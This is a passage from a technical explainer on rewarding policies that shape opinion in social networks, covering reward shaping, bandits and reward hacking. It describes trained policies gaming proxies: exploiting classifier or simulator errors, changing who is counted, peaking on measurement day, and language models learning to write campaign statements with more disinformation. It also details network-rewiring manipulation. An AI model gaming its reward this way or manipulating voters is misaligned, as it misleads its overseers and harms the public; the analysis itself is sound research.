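where s₀ is the starting state and sₙ the last one. In a run that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as the potentials have a limit. Every policy that starts in the same state then loses the same amount, Φ(s₀), so their ranking does not change. The guarantee covers good policies as well as perfect ones, since, as Klassen notes, the shift is the same for all of them. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any added reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy come out best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about how the environment behaves.

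Most simulated campaigns end, and the guarantee then needs an extra condition. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that the term γⁿΦ(sₙ) remains in the return in this case. This term depends on the final state, so it can change which policy is best. The standard remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

That remedy also shows why shaping can only supplement a separate reward for the goal, which the designer still has to define. If the ordinary reward is zero throughout and the final potential is zero, every campaign earns exactly −Φ(s₀), whether it persuades the whole city or nobody.

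If the vote takes place after a fixed number of steps T, the designer can reward the final count and use the current count as the potential until then. The reward is γmₜ − mₜ₋₁ at every step before the last and m_T − m_(T−1) at the last one. The return is then γ^(T−1) m_T − m₀, which depends only on the final and starting counts. With γ = 1, the reward at every step is the plain difference mₜ − mₜ₋₁, so undiscounted differences already reward the final count.

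A potential other than the current count may work better. Klassen suggests approximating the best return still achievable from each state. A campaign may win nobody over while it spends its first steps building links between two camps, so a potential that also counts links between the camps could guide it better. A poor approximation may slow learning, but it does not change which policy is best. Designers can also let the potential depend on time. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2012 extension of the theory gives a similar guarantee for potentials of the form Φ(s, t).

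### A reward that grows towards the end

Not every reward that combines time with changes in opinion has this guarantee. Siahkali, Samadi and Kebriaei (2024), in *Towards Opinion Shaping*, trained a policy to control bots that push the average opinion of a simulated network towards +1. Their reward is

rₜ = (t/T)(mₜ − mₜ₋₁)

where mₜ is the mean opinion of the users after step t. A change at the last step counts in full, and a change at the first of 200 steps counts for only 1/200 as much. They wanted the policy to learn that shifting opinions matters more near the end of a run.

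The weights also have a side effect, which Siahkali and colleagues do not discuss but which follows from adding up their rewards. Each intermediate mean mₜ appears twice in the sum. It enters with weight t/T as the new level at step t, and with weight −(t + 1)/T as the old level at the next step, which leaves −1/T. Without discounting, the return is therefore

m_T − (m₀ + m₁ + … + m_(T−1))/T

or the final mean opinion minus the average of all the earlier ones. High support before the last step lowers the return. With T = 4, three campaigns that all end at 0.4 give:

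| Mean opinion at steps 0 to 4 | Return |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.10 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 0, −0.2, −0.2, −0.2, 0.4 | 0.55 |

The campaign that first turns people against the favoured side gets the highest reward. Its early drop of 0.2 lowers the reward by only 0.05, because the weight at the first step is 1/4, while recovering that 0.2 at the last step adds the full 0.2. The three campaigns are equally good for a city that cares only about the final vote, but if support along the way has any value, the reward ranks them in the wrong order.

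The incentive to delay is weak at any single step of a long run. Over 200 steps, holding the mean at 0.4 for one extra step reduces the reward by 0.002, so delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the final mean by less than that. If moving opinions takes most of the run, the policy has little time to wait.

Discounting would change the incentive again, and the paper does not state a discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, for example, a gain at step 100 would have a weight of about 0.185 and the same gain at step 200 would have a weight of 0.135, so the reward would favour gains in the middle of the run.

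Siahkali and colleagues report no initial dip. They simulated 200 users for 200 steps, with starting opinions drawn evenly from −1 to +1. At each step, users move part of the way towards the opinions of the people they interact with, and the chance that two users interact depends on how far apart their opinions are. In the run they plot, the bots' opinions start near the users' mean and rise gradually towards +1.

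They explain the gradual climb as a way for the bots to stay close enough to users to interact with them. This explanation fits their formula poorly, because in both settings with tabulated results, people are more likely to interact with those they disagree with. The reward for late movement could partly explain the gradual climb. They do not report training a policy on any other reward, so their results do not show how much the weights matter.

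With 20 bots, the final mean opinion was 0.556 in the first setting and 0.573 in the second, where users changed their opinions less at each interaction and were less likely to interact with people they disagreed with. With 10 bots, the means were 0.389 and 0.074. In a second experiment, the policy placed advertisements and was penalised for exceeding its budget. The largest budget brought the mean to 0.851 in the first setting but only 0.321 in the second. The policies shifted opinion, but the size of the shift depended heavily on how the simulated users behaved.

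### A reward for early reduction

*PACIFIER*, the system that learns whom to moderate, has the opposite preference about timing. Liao and colleagues evaluate a sequence of k interventions by its accumulated normalised polarisation,

ANP = (1/k) Σₜ Pₜ / (P₀ + ε)

where P₀ is polarisation before any intervention, Pₜ is polarisation after the t-th, the sum runs from t = 1 to k, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Lower scores are better. An ANP of 0.6 means that polarisation over the sequence averaged about 60% of its starting value.

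Suppose polarisation starts at 0.50. A quick sequence brings it to 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, and a slow one to 0.50, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The quick sequence has the better ANP, 0.525 against 0.75, although it leaves polarisation two and a half times as high at the end. Siahkali and colleagues' weights, applied to reductions in polarisation, would reverse the ranking, with a return of 0.075 for the quick sequence and 0.375 for the slow one.

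The order of interventions affects ANP even when the chosen people are the same. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, final polarisation depends only on who has been moderated, so a reward based on the final level would be the same for every order. With ANP, the order that brings polarisation down soonest scores best, and any temporary rise worsens the score. Rewarding early reductions makes sense if polarisation does harm for as long as it lasts, or if the planner might have to stop early.

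The reward used in training is slightly different from the ANP. After each intervention the policy receives

rₜ = −Pₜ / n

where n is the number of people in the network. The discount factor is 1, so later polarisation counts as much as earlier polarisation. For a given network and number of interventions, the return ranks sequences in the same order as the ANP. Across networks the two can differ, because the training reward does not divide by the starting polarisation. Halving polarisation from 0.8 therefore changes the reward twice as much as halving it from 0.4 in a network of the same size. Liao and colleagues say they chose this to preserve absolute differences in polarisation.

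When interventions have different costs, each polarisation value Pₜ is multiplied by the cost of moderating the person just chosen. The policy can then improve its return by waiting until polarisation is low to moderate people with high costs.

Liao and colleagues trained the policies on networks of at most 50 people, then tested them, without further training, on 15 Twitter networks of 2,111 to 155,599 users. The ties in these networks are real, but they assigned innate opinions by camp, as in the training networks, and simulated the response to each intervention. They also kept only networks whose simulated polarisation was above 0.4. The results therefore show that the policies transfer to much larger networks with two clear camps, but they don't show how real users would react.

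When the intervention held people's expressed opinions at neutral, *PACIFIER*'s ANP was on average 21.1% better than that of PageRank, a standard measure of importance in a network and the strongest competing method. *PACIFIER* did 7.4% worse at neutralising innate opinions than a method that works directly from the model's equations, on the ten networks small enough for that method to handle.

Liao and colleagues also trained a greedy version that predicts only the immediate reward. Comparing it with the full version shows how much planning for later rewards helps. For expressed opinions in synthetic networks, planning made no difference with 30 to 50 people and improved the ANP by 6.99% with 400 to 500. On the Twitter networks, the improvement was 30.92% when interventions had different costs. Planning also helped a variant that removes people from the network.

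Although the reward requires the new equilibrium after every intervention, the trained policy works without it. Versions that received updated opinions after every intervention did only 0.21% better on average. A designer can therefore base the reward on information that will not be available when the policy is used, provided the simulator can supply it.

### Learning from a single score

On a real platform, the planner may not know anyone's innate opinion and so cannot compute a reward in advance. Cinus, Kuroki and colleagues (2025), in *Online Minimization of Polarization and Disagreement via Low-Rank Matrix Bandits*, study a learner that chooses one of several possible networks in each round, for example different settings of who sees whose posts. Once opinions settle, the learner observes a single noisy measurement of polarisation plus disagreement, which it must use to improve its later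 choices. It does not observe what the other networks would have produced.

This is a bandit problem, named after slot machines, in which a player has to find the best machine by trying them. The learner tries to minimise its regret,

R_T = Σₜ (f(Xₜ) − f(X\*))

where f is the true score, Xₜ is the choice in round t, and X\* is the best choice available. The best score is a constant, so minimising regret amounts to rewarding a low level in every round, including the rounds spent exploring. The learner gains nothing by delaying, because in this model the settled opinions depend only on the current network and the innate opinions, and an earlier choice has no lasting effect.

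One number per round is enough because the score has a simple structure. Cinus and colleagues measure polarisation as the sum of squared distances from the mean, and assume that innate opinions average zero. Polarisation plus disagreement then equals

f = Σᵢ sᵢzᵢ

where sᵢ is a person's innate opinion and zᵢ the expressed one. For the two people with innate opinions of ±1 and expressed opinions of ±1/3, this gives 2/3, made up of 2/9 polarisation and 4/9 disagreement. The learner knows the ties in every candidate network, so the only unknowns are the products of pairs of innate opinions. With 16 people there are 256 such products in a full table, but just 16 opinions determine them all.

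The learner first tries networks at random and uses the scores to estimate the pattern of innate opinions. It then searches for the best network, describing each candidate with 31 numbers instead of 256. Cinus and colleagues prove that, if the candidates are diverse enough, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the rounds therefore about doubles the total regret and halves the average regret per round.

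In the main experiments, with 8 and 16 people and 10,000 rounds, the method had lower regret and ran faster than a standard bandit algorithm that works with the full table. Further tests included up to 1,024 people. All the experiments were simulated, so waiting for opinions to settle took almost no time. A platform that tried one network a day would need about 27 years for 10,000 rounds.

A single score also limits what the learner can find out. If every innate opinion changed sign, so that supporters became opponents and vice versa, each candidate network would keep the same score. The learner can therefore work out who tends to disagree with whom, but not which camp supports the bus lane. That is enough for reducing polarisation and disagreement, but a planner who wants to increase the share of supporters would need a different measurement.

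## How a policy can raise the score and miss the goal

Suppose the city wants lower polarisation but trains its policy to raise the share of supporters, because its weekly poll measures that share. Among the ten residents, plan A raises the share from 40% to 70% and leaves polarisation at 0.50. Plan B leaves the share at 40% and lowers polarisation to 0.27. A policy that maximises the share will choose plan A, although the city would prefer plan B.

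Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built a definition on conflicts of this kind. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its expected return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if some pair of available policies, π and π′, satisfies

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that π is worse by the true reward but better by the proxy. Plans A and B are such a pair, with A as π and B as π′. If no pair satisfies both inequalities, the rewards are unhackable.

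Two plans that tie under either reward do not form a hackable pair. Plans A and C produce the same share, so the higher polarisation under plan C does not by itself make the rewards hackable. Doing nothing and plan C do form a hackable pair, because plan C raises the share by 30 percentage points and also raises polarisation, from 0.50 to 0.56. Plan A misses the city's goal, while plan C leaves the city further from it than doing nothing would have.

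### How rare a safe proxy is

Most proxies leave something out, sometimes harmlessly. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for only two of them is safe, because a higher-scoring set of rooms is never worse overall. But if the reward counts only one room, cleaning that room scores higher than cleaning the other two, even though cleaning two rooms is better.

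Under their general result, far fewer omissions are harmless. A reward is trivial if every policy gets the same return from it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, if the set of available policies contains an open set, two non-trivial rewards can be unhackable only if they are equivalent. The set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities differ from it very slightly. This condition holds for the set of all policies that choose actions based on the current state, the set of policies that come close to the best proxy return, and the set of nearly deterministic policies.

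The condition is so demanding because policies can randomise. Suppose a policy chooses once among three options. Doing nothing wins no supporters and leaves polarisation unchanged. A leaflet wins one supporter and lowers polarisation by 0.01. A public meeting wins two supporters and lowers polarisation by 0.10. The reward for winning supporters and the reward for lowering polarisation rank these options in the same order. But a policy that holds the meeting with probability 0.4 and otherwise does nothing wins 0.8 supporters on average and lowers polarisation by 0.04. The leaflet does better than this policy on supporters and worse on polarisation, so the rewards are hackable. They would agree on every such mixture only if one were a rescaled copy of the other.

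The proof assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that there are at least two actions, and that every state is reachable. It also assumes that each reward depends only on the current state and action. Opinions on a continuous scale give a finite number of states only after rounding.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the designer allows only a finite list of policies, some non-trivial proxy is always unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a gap in this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one straight line. A policy's visit counts are the discounted number of times it is expected to take each action in each state, and its expected return is the sum of these counts weighted by the rewards. If the counts do all lie on a line, the expected return under any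 non-trivial reward either rises or falls steadily along it. Any two such rewards then rank the policies in the same order or in exactly opposite orders, so no harmless simplification exists.

The finite case matters because many trained policies do not randomise when in use. *PACIFIER*, for example, always selects the person with the highest predicted value. But the theorem guarantees only that some safe proxy exists, so a designer who lists just plans A and B and uses the share as a proxy for low polarisation still has a hackable pair.

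Hackability does not predict what training will produce. Skalse and colleagues call it "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition is symmetric, so it also counts policies that serve the true goal well but score badly on the proxy, and a training run that follows the proxy will rarely find those. It ignores how much worse the true result is, and how likely training is to reach it. As *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out, hackability alone does not show whether the policy that comes out of training is beneficial or harmful. (Definitions based on the correlation between the two rewards are less strict.)

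Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. They also describe runs in which the proxy and true returns both rose at first, but then the true return collapsed while the proxy return kept rising. A designer who checks the true goal only early in training could therefore conclude that the proxy is safe.

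In a polarised network, a policy can raise its score in at least six ways without making progress on the goal. Several of these can produce deceptive posts as a by-product. Trained policies in robotics and video games have used one of the six, which is to fool a learned measure. For opinion networks, most of the evidence comes from the formulas, from optimisation methods that involve no learning, and from an experiment with human players.

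### Working only on people near the threshold

The cheapest way to raise a share is usually to push people who are already close to the threshold. Biondi and colleagues use this in a rule for choosing which links to add. Each possible link gets the score

e^(−10|zᵢ − θ|) × Δ

where zᵢ is the expressed opinion of the person who would follow someone new, θ is the threshold, and Δ is how much more favourable the new source is than the average opinion that person already sees. (Δ is zero if the source is no more favourable.) On their scale from 0 to 1, the first factor is 1 for a person at the threshold, 0.37 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.007 at a distance of 0.5. The same improvement in exposure therefore scores about 150 times as much for a person at the threshold as for one at the far end of the scale.

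This is sensible if the city only needs to win one vote. It misses the goal if the city wants durable support or less hostility, because the converts may barely support the lane and the firm opponents get no attention. Recounting with a slightly higher threshold would reveal the weak support. Plan A leaves its three new supporters at +0.1, so raising the threshold from 0 to 0.15 cuts the share from 70% back to 40%. If the plan had moved them to +0.5, the share would have stayed at 70%.

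Biondi and colleagues wrote the preference for people near the threshold into their formula, so their results do not show that a trained policy would learn it. Whether a policy could learn it depends on the simulator. *Beyond Static Graph World Models* (2026) describes a simulated network with five possible opinions, where the reward is the increase in the fraction of people who hold a target opinion. The policy picks 5% of the people at each step, and each of them adopts the target opinion with probability 0.3, whatever they thought before. Nobody in that network is close to a threshold, so training there would not teach a policy to target such people. The same reward could produce different behaviour in a Friedkin-Johnsen simulator.

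### Changing who is counted

A policy can also improve an average by removing people from it. Suppose the three firm opponents leave the platform, and the city measures the opinions of the seven remaining residents before any of them has reacted.

| Measure | All ten residents | Without the three opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of supporters | 40% | 57% |
| Median | −0.10 | +0.80 |
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.41 |
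| Polarisation | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Variance | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Disagreement | 4.35 | 2.43 |

All six measures improve, although nobody has changed their mind. This can happen even if the policy can't suspend accounts. If the reward covers only people who posted that week, the policy gets the same effect by showing opponents material that makes them stop posting.

Some measures would be less misleading than others if the three doubtful residents also left. The share would reach 100% and the variance would fall to zero, but polarisation would rise to 0.64 because everyone remaining would be at +0.8.

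In one variant of *PACIFIER*, Liao and colleagues delete each selected person and all their ties, let the remaining opinions settle, and average polarisation over the people who are left. On the Twitter networks, this variant improved on PageRank by 19.2%. In principle, part of such a gain could come from leaving people out of the average.

Two details suggest that this explanation is incomplete. First, *PACIFIER* improved by 90.4% on a competing method that removed the people with the most extreme expressed opinions. Second, deleting an entire camp would raise polarisation to its maximum of 1 under Liao and colleagues' measure. The members of the other camp, who all have an innate opinion of +1, would have nobody to moderate them, so they would all express +1. If the reward had been the variance, deleting one camp would have given a perfect score of zero.

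Liao and colleagues do not report polarisation over the original population, which would show whether it fell once removed people are counted. To compute it, a designer includes everyone present at the start and assigns each removed person a plausible opinion. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people without ties express their innate opinions, here +1 or −1, so each removed person adds 1 to the sum of squared opinions. Suppose a network of 100 people starts with a polarisation of 0.50, and removing ten of them lowers it to 0.45 among the other 90. Over all 100 people, polarisation is (90 × 0.45 + 10) / 100 = 0.505, slightly higher than at the start.

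### Changing what people express but not what they believe

The two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 show how far apart belief and expression can get. With a tie of weight w between them, the first person's expressed opinion settles where z₁ = (1 + wz₂)/(1 + w). By symmetry z₂ = −z₁, so

z₁ = 1/(1 + 2w) and z₂ = −1/(1 + 2w)

A policy that controls how often each sees the other's posts can choose w.

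| Tie weight | Expressed opinions | Polarisation | Distance between each person's innate and expressed opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | ±0.33 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| 10 | ±0.05 | 0.002 | 0.95 |

At a weight of 10, the measured polarisation is almost zero. Disagreement has also fallen, from 0.44 at a weight of 1 to 0.09, even though the formula multiplies the squared difference by a larger weight. The two people's innate opinions are still at opposite ends of the scale, so if they followed those opinions in a secret ballot, their votes would still cancel out.

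In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, an intervention that works only through ties cannot change people's beliefs. This is a failure only if the goal concerns beliefs. A city that wants civil public meetings may care mainly about what people express.

*PACIFIER* shows that, at least in simulation, trained policies can score highly by changing expressed opinions without changing any beliefs. But Liao and colleagues chose this type of intervention themselves, so the result does not show that a policy would change expression rather than beliefs if it could change either.

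People may also have their own reasons for posting views they do not hold. *Strategic Expression, Popularity Traps, and Welfare in Social Media* (2026) models a population with two opposing views and a neutral one, in which the number of people who post each view can differ from the number who hold it. If real users behave like this, a policy could change the measured opinions by altering the incentives to post, without persuading anyone.

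An anonymous survey can reveal the problem if its results stay the same while the public score improves. In a simulator, the designer can read the innate opinions directly, or restore the original tie weights and let people update their expressed opinions again. In the two-person example, resetting the weight to zero returns both expressed opinions to ±1 at the next update.

### Rewiring the network

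Adding links can turn a minority view into the majority of expressed opinions. In Biondi and colleagues' main setting, everyone gives their innate opinion a weight of 0.2 (their stubbornness) and splits the remaining 0.8 equally among the people they follow. Opinions run from 0 to 1, and the threshold for counting as a supporter is 0.5. Suppose someone with innate opinion 0 follows one person, also at 0. If the platform gets them to follow two more people, both at 1, their expressed opinion rises to 0.8 × (0 + 1 + 1)/3, or about 0.53, so they count as a supporter even though their innate opinion is still 0.

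On a network of 1,224 political blogs with 19,184 links between them, Biondi and colleagues flipped the majority without changing innate opinions by adding about 11% more links, or fewer than two per blog. None of the methods they tested that change individuals' openness to influence could flip it. They suggest this is because the network is split into tightly clustered camps, and a new link can carry influence directly from one camp to the other.

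A Reddit network that started close to the threshold needed only 5% more links, while a Twitter network where only 25.5% of users started on the favoured side needed 27% more. With a reward based on the share of expressed opinions, the Twitter result would count as a majority win, even though a secret vote by innate opinion could still go against the favoured side by about three to one.

These results come from optimisation methods and ranking rules, not from a policy that learned the rewiring by trial and error. Biondi and colleagues also assume that people accept every suggested link. The outcome also depends on who is open to influence. When Biondi and colleagues made the best-connected users of the Twitter network the most open, no method reached the threshold, because the favoured users were themselves well connected and drifted towards everyone else.

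In *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019) give evidence that network structure can sway real people. They recruited 2,520 people to play a voting game, usually with two parties of 12 players. For 240 seconds, players could change their intended vote while watching a poll of six players' current intentions. A player earned 2 if their own party finished with more than 60% of the vote, 0.5 if the other party did, and nothing if neither did. Players therefore had a reason to back their own party, but also to give in if it seemed to be losing.

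The network determined who appeared in whose poll. Every player appeared in the same number of polls, so everyone had the same influence, but one party could use its influence more efficiently. With 24 polls of six players, each party fills 72 places. Suppose 18 players see four yellow players and two purple ones, and the other six players see only purple ones. Yellow then has a majority in three quarters of the polls, although the parties are the same size. Purple has used half its places to fill six polls, when four places in each would have been enough for a majority.

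Stewart and colleagues call this information gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. To measure it, they let Δᵢ be the fraction of player i's poll that belongs to the player's own party, and define

aᵢ = Δᵢ if Δᵢ ≥ 1/2, and aᵢ = −(1 − Δᵢ) otherwise

The influence gap is the average of aᵢ in one party minus the average in the other. In the example, if the six players who see only purple are themselves purple, yellow's average is 0.67 and purple's is 0.17, so the gap is 0.5.

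In games with a gap of that size, the favoured party won 57% of the vote on average and up to 67%. Six strategically placed bots that never changed their vote gave a smaller advantage, averaging 53%. When both parties had equally one-sided polls, neither gained, but the proportion of games in which either party passed 60% fell from 55% to 15%. Two rival campaigns that each trained a policy to raise their own vote share could plausibly have the same result.

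The researchers designed these networks by hand, and a small paid game differs from an election. But the experiment shows that rearranging who sees whom can change people's votes even when their party and incentives stay fixed.

A designer can check for this in a trained policy's network by comparing the mix of opinions in each person's feed with the mix in the population. If supporters are 40% of the population but a majority in most feeds, the policy has probably redistributed exposure. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (2022) extends the influence gap to more than two parties. It uses a network in which everyone sees everyone as a reference point, because influence there matches the parties' actual shares.

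### Exploiting errors in measurement

In most of the simulations above, the designer can read opinions directly. On a platform where people write text, the designer has to estimate them with a stance classifier, a program that predicts which side a post's author is on. A policy can then raise its reward by producing posts that the classifier misclassifies.

Suppose a classifier handles ordinary posts well but takes half of all sarcastic ones literally, so "what a wonderful bus lane" can count as support. The city has four supporters and six other residents. If the policy annoys those six into posting sarcastically, the classifier will count about three of them as supporters. The measured share of supporters rises to 70%, the same as under plan A, while the real share stays at 40%. High accuracy on ordinary posts does little to prevent this, because the policy can change which kinds of posts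 people write.

Skalse and colleagues mention a similar case in which a trained robot fooled the learned model that supplied its reward by positioning itself between the camera and the object it was supposed to grasp. They also cite many examples of trained programs exploiting learned rewards in Atari games.

*PolicySim*, the simulation in which language models play the users, has some of the conditions that could let a policy raise its score and miss the goal in an opinion network. In each round, the simulated users write responses, the recommender ranks content by predicted reward and learns from the reward it receives, and the system updates a stance score for each user. If the reward were computed from those scores, the recommender could learn to exploit their errors. The set-up makes this possible, but the paper does not report it happening.

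People could detect the problem by reading a random sample of posts from before and after training. If they agree with the classifier on the earlier posts but disagree on the later ones, and most of the disagreements are ones where the classifier's label raises the score, the policy is probably exploiting the classifier's errors.

A policy can also exploit errors in the simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to simulators, calling a simulator exploitable if some policy beats another in simulation but loses to it in reality. For example, the Friedkin-Johnsen model does not allow for people reacting against opposing views. If real people do, a policy that adds links between the camps would beat doing nothing in the simulator but lose to it on the platform. The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the set of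 policies is large. For a finite list of policies, a safe proxy reward is guaranteed to exist, but the paper finds no equivalent guarantee for simulators.

### Peaking on the day of measurement

A reward based on the final level of polarisation does not depend on anything that happens after the last reading. In the two-person example, a policy could raise the tie weight to 10 shortly before that reading and set it back to zero afterwards. It would receive nearly the full reward for reducing polarisation, but the two people would soon express opposite extremes again.

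The deadline also changes whom a campaign should target. Brede, Restocchi and Stein (2018), in *Effects of Time Horizons on Influence Maximization in the Voter Dynamics*, studied a campaign that tries to win votes in the voter model against an opponent who picks targets at random. The campaign becomes an extra contact for each person it targets. Someone with two neighbours copies the campaign in a third of their updates, while someone with 100 neighbours copies it in about one in 100. People with many neighbours therefore take much longer to win over, but they then influence many others.

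Brede and colleagues simulated campaigns in 100-person networks and found that the best targets for a short campaign were people with few ties, while the best for a long one were the most connected. Short campaigns also did better by targeting people who currently disagreed with them. A city that wants lasting support but rewards the level of support on an early date would therefore tend to choose the wrong people. The researchers found the best targets by repeatedly swapping one person for another and keeping the swap if it helped. They did not train a policy, so the finding is about which targets score best by a given deadline.

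Siahkali and colleagues provide the closest evidence from trained policies. Their reward favours late changes, but they report no measurements after the last step. In the advertising run they plot, the policy had nearly exhausted its budget by step 175 of 200 and kept its spending to a minimum from then on. That run therefore does not look like a campaign designed to peak at the last step.

Running the simulation past the deadline with the intervention switched off can test whether a gain lasts, but the result depends on the opinion model. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, once the original ties and innate opinions are restored, expressed opinions return to their original equilibrium and every gain disappears. In Siahkali and colleagues' model, users have no innate opinions and move only towards other people's. Without the bots, their opinions would stay within the range they had reached, so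 the gain would appear to last even if real people would soon return to their old views.

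## What experiments found when opinion scores were optimised

Several experiments, from simulated networks to conversations with tens of thousands of people, have raised an opinion score and then measured something the score left out. What was left out usually got worse, though often by less than the best-known figures suggest.

### Less disagreement, more polarisation

To keep people scrolling, a platform may show them posts they agree with. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, this amounts to lowering disagreement. Chitra and Musco (2019), in *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks*, simulated a platform that adjusts ties to lower disagreement and found that polarisation could increase manyfold.

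The example of the two people with innate opinions of +1 and −1 shows why. With a tie of weight 1, their disagreement is 0.44 and their polarisation is 0.11. If the platform cuts the tie, disagreement falls to 0 because no linked pair is left, but polarisation rises to 1 because both people return to their innate opinions.

Suppose the platform lowers the weight by 0.2 at a time, and before each cut predicts the new disagreement by assuming that nobody's opinion will change.

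| Tie weight | Predicted disagreement | Disagreement once opinions settle | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | – | 0.44 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Cutting the weight between two people lets their opinions drift apart, which increases the squared difference that the weight multiplies. If opinions are held fixed, every cut appears to reduce disagreement. Once opinions adjust, disagreement does not fall below its starting value until the weight reaches 0.2, by which time polarisation has more than quadrupled.

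An identity that Chitra and Musco take from earlier work explains where the disagreement goes. When ties are two-way and opinions have settled,

P + 2D + I = constant

where P is the sum of squared distances from the mean expressed opinion, D is disagreement, and I is the sum of squared gaps between each person's innate and expressed opinions. The constant depends only on the innate opinions, and for the two people it is 2. A platform that lowers D must therefore raise P, I or both. Cutting the tie puts everything into P. Strengthening it to 10 also lowers D, but puts nearly everything into I.

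Chitra and Musco's platform works like the one in the table. In each round, opinions settle, and the platform then chooses the tie weights that minimise disagreement as if those opinions were fixed. It repeats this until the network stops changing. Two constraints apply. Each user's total tie weight must stay the same, and the new weights wᵢⱼ must stay close to the original weights vᵢⱼ:

Σᵢⱼ (wᵢⱼ − vᵢⱼ)² < ε² Σᵢⱼ vᵢⱼ²

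A larger ε allows larger changes. Without the constraint on totals, the platform could lower disagreement just by reducing users' total tie weight, in effect making people spend less time on the network.

That constraint forbids the cut in the two-person example but allows the same outcome in a larger network. In a network with two people at +1 and two at −1, where each person has a tie to their ally and a tie of weight b to one opponent, expressed opinions settle at ±1/(1 + 2b). The weight of the tie between allies has no effect, because allies already express the same view. Moving weight from opponents to allies therefore changes opinions exactly as much as cutting the ties to opponents.

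Chitra and Musco prove a similar result for large random networks with two opposed camps. Up to a constant factor, polarisation per person is 1/(1 + 2b)², where b is now the average number of ties a person has to the other camp. Reducing b from ten to one raises the formula's value from 0.0023 to 0.11, a factor of about 49. They call the low-polarisation state "fragile consensus" because people express similar views only while the ties between the camps last.

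The experiments used a network of 556 Reddit users who posted in a politics forum and one of 548 Twitter users who discussed the 2013 Delhi election. Expressed opinions were estimated from the sentiment of users' posts, and the model was then used to infer rough innate opinions from them. With ε = 0.5, polarisation rose by a factor of about 700 on Reddit and about 60 on Twitter.

These ratios are so large partly because both networks started close to agreement. Chitra and Musco's measure of polarisation, P, cannot exceed the number of users, so P can rise 700-fold only if it started at 0.0014 or less per user. The ratio alone does not show that Reddit split into two hostile camps.

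The platform did not always achieve its own aim of reducing disagreement either. On Reddit, disagreement also rose for every ε below 0.7, as it does after the first cuts in the table. At ε = 0.5, the optimiser therefore failed at both the platform's aim and the true goal, because it did not account for how people would react.

Chitra and Musco's remedy adds a penalty, γ Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ², to the quantity the platform minimises. If a user's total weight is 4, spreading it evenly over four ties gives a sum of squares of 4, and over two ties gives 8. The penalty therefore discourages the platform from concentrating each user's attention on a few like-minded contacts. With γ = 0.2, polarisation rose by at most 4% and disagreement by at most 5%, whatever the value of ε.

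They present the penalty as a remedy with very little downside for the platform. But the platform set out to lower disagreement, so in cases where disagreement rose, it would have scored better by leaving the network alone. The experiment shows that the penalty prevents most of the damage, but not that a platform can safely optimise this score and still gain from it.

### Campaign statements chosen by simulated voters

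Campaigns change opinions through what they say, which tie weights cannot represent. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to write campaign statements preferred by simulated voters, then checked the statements for disinformation and populist rhetoric.

The experiments used two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each model read the biography of a US congressional candidate and wrote two statements on the candidate's behalf. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 voters with different personas, each of whom commented on the statements and picked one.

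El and Zou tried two ways of learning from these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the less popular statement and trained the model to make the more popular one likelier. The quantity to minimise is

L = −E[log π(m | a)]

where π is the model's probability of writing the preferred statement m, given the biography a, and E is the average over the training examples. In the second method, text feedback, the model also learned to predict the 20 voters' comments. A comment can show which part of a statement worked, while a vote applies to the whole of it.

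The test set was 1,024 biographies that the model had not trained on. GPT-4o compared each statement with the biography and flagged possible harms, and human evaluators checked whether its judgements were accurate.

| Model and training | Wins against the untrained model | Populism | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 26.69% | 5.70% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.41% | 30.01% | 6.97% |
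| Qwen, text feedback | 53.04% | 29.87% | 7.23% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 23.02% | 5.08% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.16% | 24.45% | 6.41% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.87% | 24.97% | 6.41% |

The abstract reports that "a 4.9% gain in vote share" came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The term "vote share" is misleading because the voters chose between statements from the same model before and after training, with no rival candidate involved. A tie would be 50%, so the result of 54.87% means that voters somewhat preferred the new wording, not that the candidate would gain 4.9 points in an election.

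The abstract also combines figures from different models. Llama with text feedback gained 4.9 points, while its disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populism by 8.5%. The abstract's figures of 22.3% for disinformation and 12.5% for populism come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, which gained only 2.4 points. The 4.9-point gain therefore came with a larger rise in disinformation and a smaller rise in populism than the abstract suggests.

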